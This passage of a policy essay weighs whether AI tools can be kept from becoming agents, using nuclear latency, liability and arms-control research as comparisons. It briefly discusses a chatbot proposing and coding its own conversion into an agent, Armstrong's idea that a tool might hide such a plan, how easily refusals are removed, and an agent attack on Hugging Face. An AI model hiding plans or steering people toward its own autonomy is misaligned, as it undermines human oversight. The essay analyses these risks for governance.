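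With only nine successes, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI progressed further through most of the steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, although the results were also consistent with no benefit. The models also date from mid-2025.

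Novices gain a lot from AI when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work seems to be harder. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' experiment rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they needed to see how to do the physical steps.

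An agent without a robot would have the same problem in a laboratory, so a ban on agents would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. Agency adds far more to hacking, because a computer can carry out every step. A tool-only regime therefore removes more danger for some kinds of harm than for others, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons removes the same danger wherever it applies.

### Whether a capable tool would make itself an agent

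Some people think a strong enough tool would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines that an AI tool's owner asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anyone the owner could hire. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

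This need not be explicit in the plan. Armstrong suggests that the plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

One reader replied that tools are passive, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent to carry on. The answer was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan may still turn the tool into an agent.

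I think the reply is right that proposing a plan is not pursuing it. Karnofsky's route planner does nothing to make a driver take the route it ranks first. Armstrong goes too far when he calls the tool "motivated" to become an agent, because a high score in a ranking is not a motive. He adds that the tool might hide its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, but a system with preferences about what people do with its answers is no longer just a tool.

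The argument also applies only to a tool whose search includes the tool itself as an available resource. A route planner searches a map of roads, so it will never recommend that it be converted into an agent.

A general chatbot might suggest its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks it for the cheapest way to get a month of clerical work done, running the chatbot in a loop could be an excellent answer, and the chatbot could also write the program that does this. Nobody has been deceived, and the person is free to ignore the suggestion, but some people will accept it. A good AI tool can do much of the work of converting itself into an agent, whereas a reactor can supply a state with plutonium but cannot help engineer the weapon.

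### Other things to forbid

Regulators could choose a different counterpart for the weapon. The distances below are for the permitted system that is closest to the forbidden one, and they draw on the earlier estimates of conversion costs:

| What the rule forbids | Can people recognise it? | Closest permitted system | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | Poorly | Chatbot trained to use tools | Minutes to a day |
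| Particular dangerous skills | Fairly well, by testing | Model that has the skill but refuses to use it | Hours to days |
| Superintelligence | Not yet | The best existing agents | Unknown |
| General capability above a threshold | Well, if the threshold is a compute limit | Model just below the threshold | Short at the edge, long for most models |
| Agency combined with generality and high capability | Poorly | Strong general chatbot | Minutes to a day, or 1 to 6 months if it has never learned to act |

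Dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, come closest to being harmful by function. A rule against them would cover tools as well as agents, so it could apply to an expert virology system that only answers questions. However, people who defend computer networks need many of the same skills as people who attack them.

The distance depends on how the developer kept the skill out of reach. Refusals are easy to remove. Filtering the training data has worked better for biology, but it might not work as well for hacking, which is closely tied to ordinary programming.

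Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, has no civilian users to object to a ban because nobody has built it. Many people would still want the medicines and inventions it might provide. Its main weakness as a legal category is that nobody can list the steps that lead to it. Physicists know the paths to a bomb, so the IAEA can plan inspections around them. A ban on superintelligence alone would also have permitted the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

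A threshold of general capability puts more distance between most permitted systems and the forbidden one, since a weak model cannot cross it with a loop or a few examples. Suppose a company may use only a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, that margin lasts a little over two years. If better post-training also cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, the margin lasts only eight months. Like any compute cap, the threshold would also forbid strong systems that never act.

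Aguirre's combination of agency, generality and high capability best describes what went wrong at Hugging Face. Those agents could act, could do whatever kinds of work the attack required, and were very good at it. A ban on this combination would also spare self-driving cars and weak assistants, so the public would lose less than under a ban on all agents.

But systems with two of the three properties differ in how close they are to having all three. A self-driving car would need a new general model and a weak general agent would need a much stronger one, while a strong general chatbot may need only a loop. The combination of properties is a better way to identify the danger than agency alone, but the most capable permitted tools are just as close to the forbidden system under either definition.

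## Whether the comparison supports or undermines tool-only rules

The argument's fourth premise, that turning an AI tool into an agent is slow, costly and visible, fails for the leading chatbots because they are too close to agents. It holds for a protein-structure predictor and partly for a strong chat model that has never been trained to act. But if a tool-only regime still allows the most useful tools, its supporters cannot count on the distance between tools and agents to protect the ban.

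Tool-only rules might hold even if tools are easy to convert into agents. Japan has been perhaps months from a bomb for decades and has kept its promise not to build one. If something other than technical difficulty held Japan back, AI rules might be able to rely on it too.

### Countries that could build a bomb and did not

Only ten of the 31 latent countries that Fuhrmann and Tkach counted went on to acquire an arsenal. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues more broadly that countries with nuclear energy programmes have been no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He says an energy programme attracts monitoring, which can expose a weapons programme alongside it, and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. In a seminar of the same title at Harvard's Belfer Center, he added that an energy programme lets a government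 hedge, which reduces its incentive to build the weapon.

Miller's Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, claims only that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been "significantly" more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* disputes this. It says that if an energy programme means a power reactor in operation or under construction, countries that have one are more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. Both claims could be true, because governments have started so few weapons programmes that even a doubling could be due to chance.

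For AI, Miller's reasons matter more than the exact rate. A company that sells AI tools to the public is exposed much as a country with reactors is. Officials know where it is and can threaten its chip supply, customers and bank accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has far less to lose and is not monitored.

### What latency does for a country

Governments might also stop short of a bomb because latency itself is useful to them. In 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann begins *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of *Influence Without Arms*, with this threat, and describes three ways such threats might deter an attack. An attack may drive the victim to build a bomb, the victim may build one during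 the war and strike back later, or the attacker may not be sure that the victim has no bomb already.

A threat of this kind must come with a believable promise to stay unarmed if rivals leave the country alone. Otherwise, rivals have a reason to attack early. Fuhrmann therefore argues that latency can make a country safer but can also cause instability.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017) are less hopeful. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, they compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. The later sanctions and bombing fit that forecast, although a single case can't confirm it.

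Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds a "sweet spot" of nuclear latency for countries that want concessions from Washington. A country with too little latency can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one with too much may find it hard to promise that it will stop. *When personalism matters* (2024) reports that some scholars find that latent states start more international conflicts, while others find no relationship.

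Secrecy may explain some of the variation. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found in *Atomic Ambiguity* that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants, but fewer to countries that worked to keep their plants secret. None of these studies can easily separate the effects of latency from its causes. A country with dangerous neighbours is more likely to build an enrichment plant, and more likely to face threats whether or not it builds one.

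The benefits of latency are therefore too uncertain to explain most of the restraint. Alliances, inspection and the consequences of being caught are more likely explanations, as they were for Japan. A tool-only regime could use all three against governments and large companies. Hedging could also help, because obeying the ban is less risky for a company that knows it could have agents running within a day if the ban collapsed.

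### Thirty governments or a million users

Restraint has to be much more reliable when many people could break the rule. Suppose each of 30 governments with nuclear latency has a 1 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so that year is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74 per cent.

Now suppose a million people have a model they could convert, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. Each person is a thousand times less likely than a government to break the rule, but on average ten will break it. The chance that nobody breaks it is about 0.005 per cent.

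Ten private agents are less dangerous than ten nuclear bombs. A ban on agents could therefore be useful even if some people broke it, as speed limits are, provided that most illegal agents did little damage. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents running at a leading company's expense, which no hobbyist could have matched. But tolerating some cheating becomes more dangerous as individual agents become more capable.

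The nuclear record therefore supports a ban that applies to a few large, known organisations, but not a plan that depends on nobody privately converting a tool into an agent.

### Why agents would outcompete tools

A government can have security reasons for wanting a bomb, but most of the time it has little use for one. The incentive to turn AI tools into agents, by contrast, may be constant. The essayist Gwern claims this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools both in business and in intelligence.

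The business argument for removing the person from a process starts with delay. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can't more than double the system's speed. The person's share of the delay also grows as the software gets faster. Suppose a computer takes nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a person takes one minute to approve the result. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better model cuts the assessment to six seconds, removing the person makes the process 11 times faster.

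Human checks may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The intelligence argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Each test shows only whether the alloy melts at a given temperature. The program needs about a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Gwern's larger example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning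 to predict human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The business argument is strong, and companies' rush to sell agents since 2025 fits it. The intelligence argument is weaker than it seems, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including some that no tool-only rule would forbid, such as a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. A developer could also let a model learn by acting in a simulator and then sell it purely as an adviser, which would give the public most of the extra intelligence in a legal tool. Unfortunately, someone could convert that tool into an agent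 in a day.

The proof also compares only how well the two systems perform, and ignores who pays when an agent does something harmful.

### What liability changes

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. The essay also cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. The pressure therefore depends partly on costs, which governments can change.

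Aguirre would do this with strict liability for the most dangerous systems and exemptions for safer ones. A company would then gain from converting a tool only if

S > q × p × H

where S is what the agent saves on each task, p is the chance that it causes serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, and q is the chance that the victims can trace the harm to the company and collect.

Suppose an agent saves $5 a task and causes $1 million of damage once in 100,000 tasks. The expected damage is $10 a task, so a company that always had to pay for it would keep using the tool instead of the agent. If victims could collect only a third of the time, the expected payment would fall to $3.33 a task and the agent would be profitable. Liability therefore works best together with logs and registration, which make it easier to trace the harm.

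Liability works badly for harm that exceeds the company's assets. A firm worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, and a hobbyist can pay for almost nothing. Hatz describes research on how nuclear liability law deals with very large accidents. The law typically makes the plant's operator liable, limits the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Compulsory insurance would help with AI too, since an insurer would want to know whether a system described as a tool really was one. A limit on liability would not help, because the company would no longer face the full cost of a disaster.

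Armed forces are harder to influence because they don't expect to be sued over faster drones. Their restraint would have to come from an agreement with rivals.

### Which technologies governments have managed to limit

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. This supports the first premise, that governments can permit one form of a technology and ban another. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain in *Dual Use Deception* why governments manage this for some technologies and not others.

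Their theory has two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, how far the two development paths overlap, how the technology is deployed, and how fast it can be converted. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When the two uses look alike, other states need closer inspection to detect cheating, but if the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

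Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies, some of which changed position over time:

- **Easy to distinguish, few uses.** Long-range rockets in the 1970s are an example, and the superpowers agreed to limit them.
- **Easy to distinguish, many uses.** The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without any inspections, because heavy guns and armour are hard to mistake for anything on a merchant ship.
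- **Hard to distinguish, few uses.** Nuclear technology belongs here. States reached an agreement, but it needed intrusive inspections.
- **Hard to distinguish, many uses.** Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found here was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification.

Rockets show that a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect space launch sites too, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites for missiles and space launches. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s they kept their missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites, and the Americans dropped their demand.

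When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

### Nuclear technology and AI agents on the two scales

The entries for nuclear technology follow Vaynman and Volpe. Those for AI apply their tests to the line between tools and agents:

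| Test | Nuclear technology | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | The same plants make fuel and bomb material | The same weights and chips serve both |
| Development paths | Overlap until the last stage | Overlap until the developer trains the model to act |
| Deployment | A weapons programme can look like a peaceful one | A private loop can look like ordinary use of a chatbot |
| Speed of conversion | Faster as material accumulates | Minutes to months |
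| Range of uses | Mostly electricity and deterrence | Programming, office work, research, military planning and more |
| Cost of one more unit | High | Almost nothing for a copy |

Nuclear technology and AI are surprisingly similar in the first four rows. American intelligence officials wrote in 1963 that the early stages of the plutonium route were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". So the third premise, that nuclear technology met the condition well enough, is only partly true. The step to a bomb was slow and costly for most countries, but it was visible only because they let inspectors in.

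States could accept nuclear inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces or industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. An inspector who could examine an AI company's models and code might learn things that mattered to dozens of industries and to the army. By this reasoning, AI's wide use is as serious an obstacle to inspection as the short time needed to convert a tool into an agent.

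Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to end up in the dead zone. They suggest that governments limit what states do with the technology instead of what they possess, and acknowledge that this means responding after the damage is done.

Their evidence does not quite cover AI, because they left out enabling technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement. The theory is a good reason for pessimism about a treaty between rivals, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

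The comparison also applies less to domestic law, because a government that inspects its own companies doesn't reveal secrets to an enemy. For a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers some hope. Industry uses chemicals widely, but chemical weapons have only a small military role, and states accepted intrusive inspections once negotiators had protected trade secrets. A treaty on AI agents would be harder, since armed forces want AI for almost everything.

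Developers could also make tools easier to distinguish from agents. Hatz cites Hickey, who draws this lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Chips that run only approved models would help, as would requiring agents to run on separate, registered servers.

### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most of the works therefore borrow institutions and ideas rather than compare how long it takes to convert a permitted technology into a forbidden one.

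Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" attract the most criticism. Researchers point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Many now expect several overlapping bodies instead of one agency. Work on domestic safety is more optimistic, partly because a national regulator can demand evidence of safety before a company goes ahead.

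Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, which somewhat favours her conclusion that the comparison is useful. This criterion would have excluded an article that simply rejected the comparison, although she does answer critics who reject it. For tool-only rules, the most useful lessons in her review concern remedies that governments tried or considered for nuclear technology.

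### Four ways to repair the rule

A government could draw the line earlier, at capability or training compute, so that the models closest to dangerous agents would not exist even as tools. The public would then give up the strongest tools, including ones that would never have become agents. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the line would also need constant revision, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a fixed compute limit.

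Another remedy is custody, in which a few supervised organisations hold all strong general models and offer the public hosted access. People would lose new open-weight models, much independent research, and the ability to keep their data on their own machines. The custodians would gain a great deal of power, and they could themselves convert the models into agents.

Countries outside the arrangement might also refuse to accept it. Hatz describes research that attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly to Soviet fears that it would make American dominance permanent. She also cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. A thief needs only one copy of a model, and custody does not cover models that people have already downloaded.

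Governments could instead police the use of agents at scale, much as Vaynman and Volpe recommend. By Aguirre's rough estimate, a thousand copies working at human speed would need about 1,000 to 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though efficiency has improved since. An operation of that size leaves electricity bills, rental contracts and employees who might talk. Governments would have to give up on preventing small cases and accept discovering some large ones only after they had caused harm. They would also have to monitor much legitimate business.

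The strictest remedy is to permit only narrow tools, which are a long way from general agents. But people would lose the general chatbot, the AI tool most of them use. If Drexler is right about the economics of narrow tools, this loss would be smaller than it looks. The remedy would also require removing general models from circulation.

Combining custody with an earlier line comes closest to the nuclear arrangement that has worked best, in which a country runs power reactors but has no enrichment or reprocessing plants of its own. This would not be a simple tool-only regime, because it would restrict who may hold a strong tool. Policing use at scale would still be worthwhile for models already outside custody.

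### How a limit would end

Any of these limits would hold back useful technology, so governments would want to know when they could lift it. Finke examined how earlier agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, handle this. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single country.

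Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments would raise in steps. Ideally, each step would follow a fall in risk, but the conditions that are easiest to verify are often the least informative about risk. For example, anyone can verify that five years have passed, but companies could spend those years preparing to race on the last day. A panel of experts could judge the risk directly, but governments might not accept its judgment. Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to specify the conditions for safe development once the period ends.

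Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up. Four months is fairly short, since about three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

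That reasoning suits a compute cap, where a country that leaves may still have to build something. Under a tool-only ban, a country with a strong chatbot could have agents on the day it left, but so could every other country with a similar chatbot. Open withdrawal would therefore give it little advantage over them. Secret conversion would be a bigger worry, because a country that used agents for a year to improve its own AI could build a lead that its rivals couldn't close in a day.
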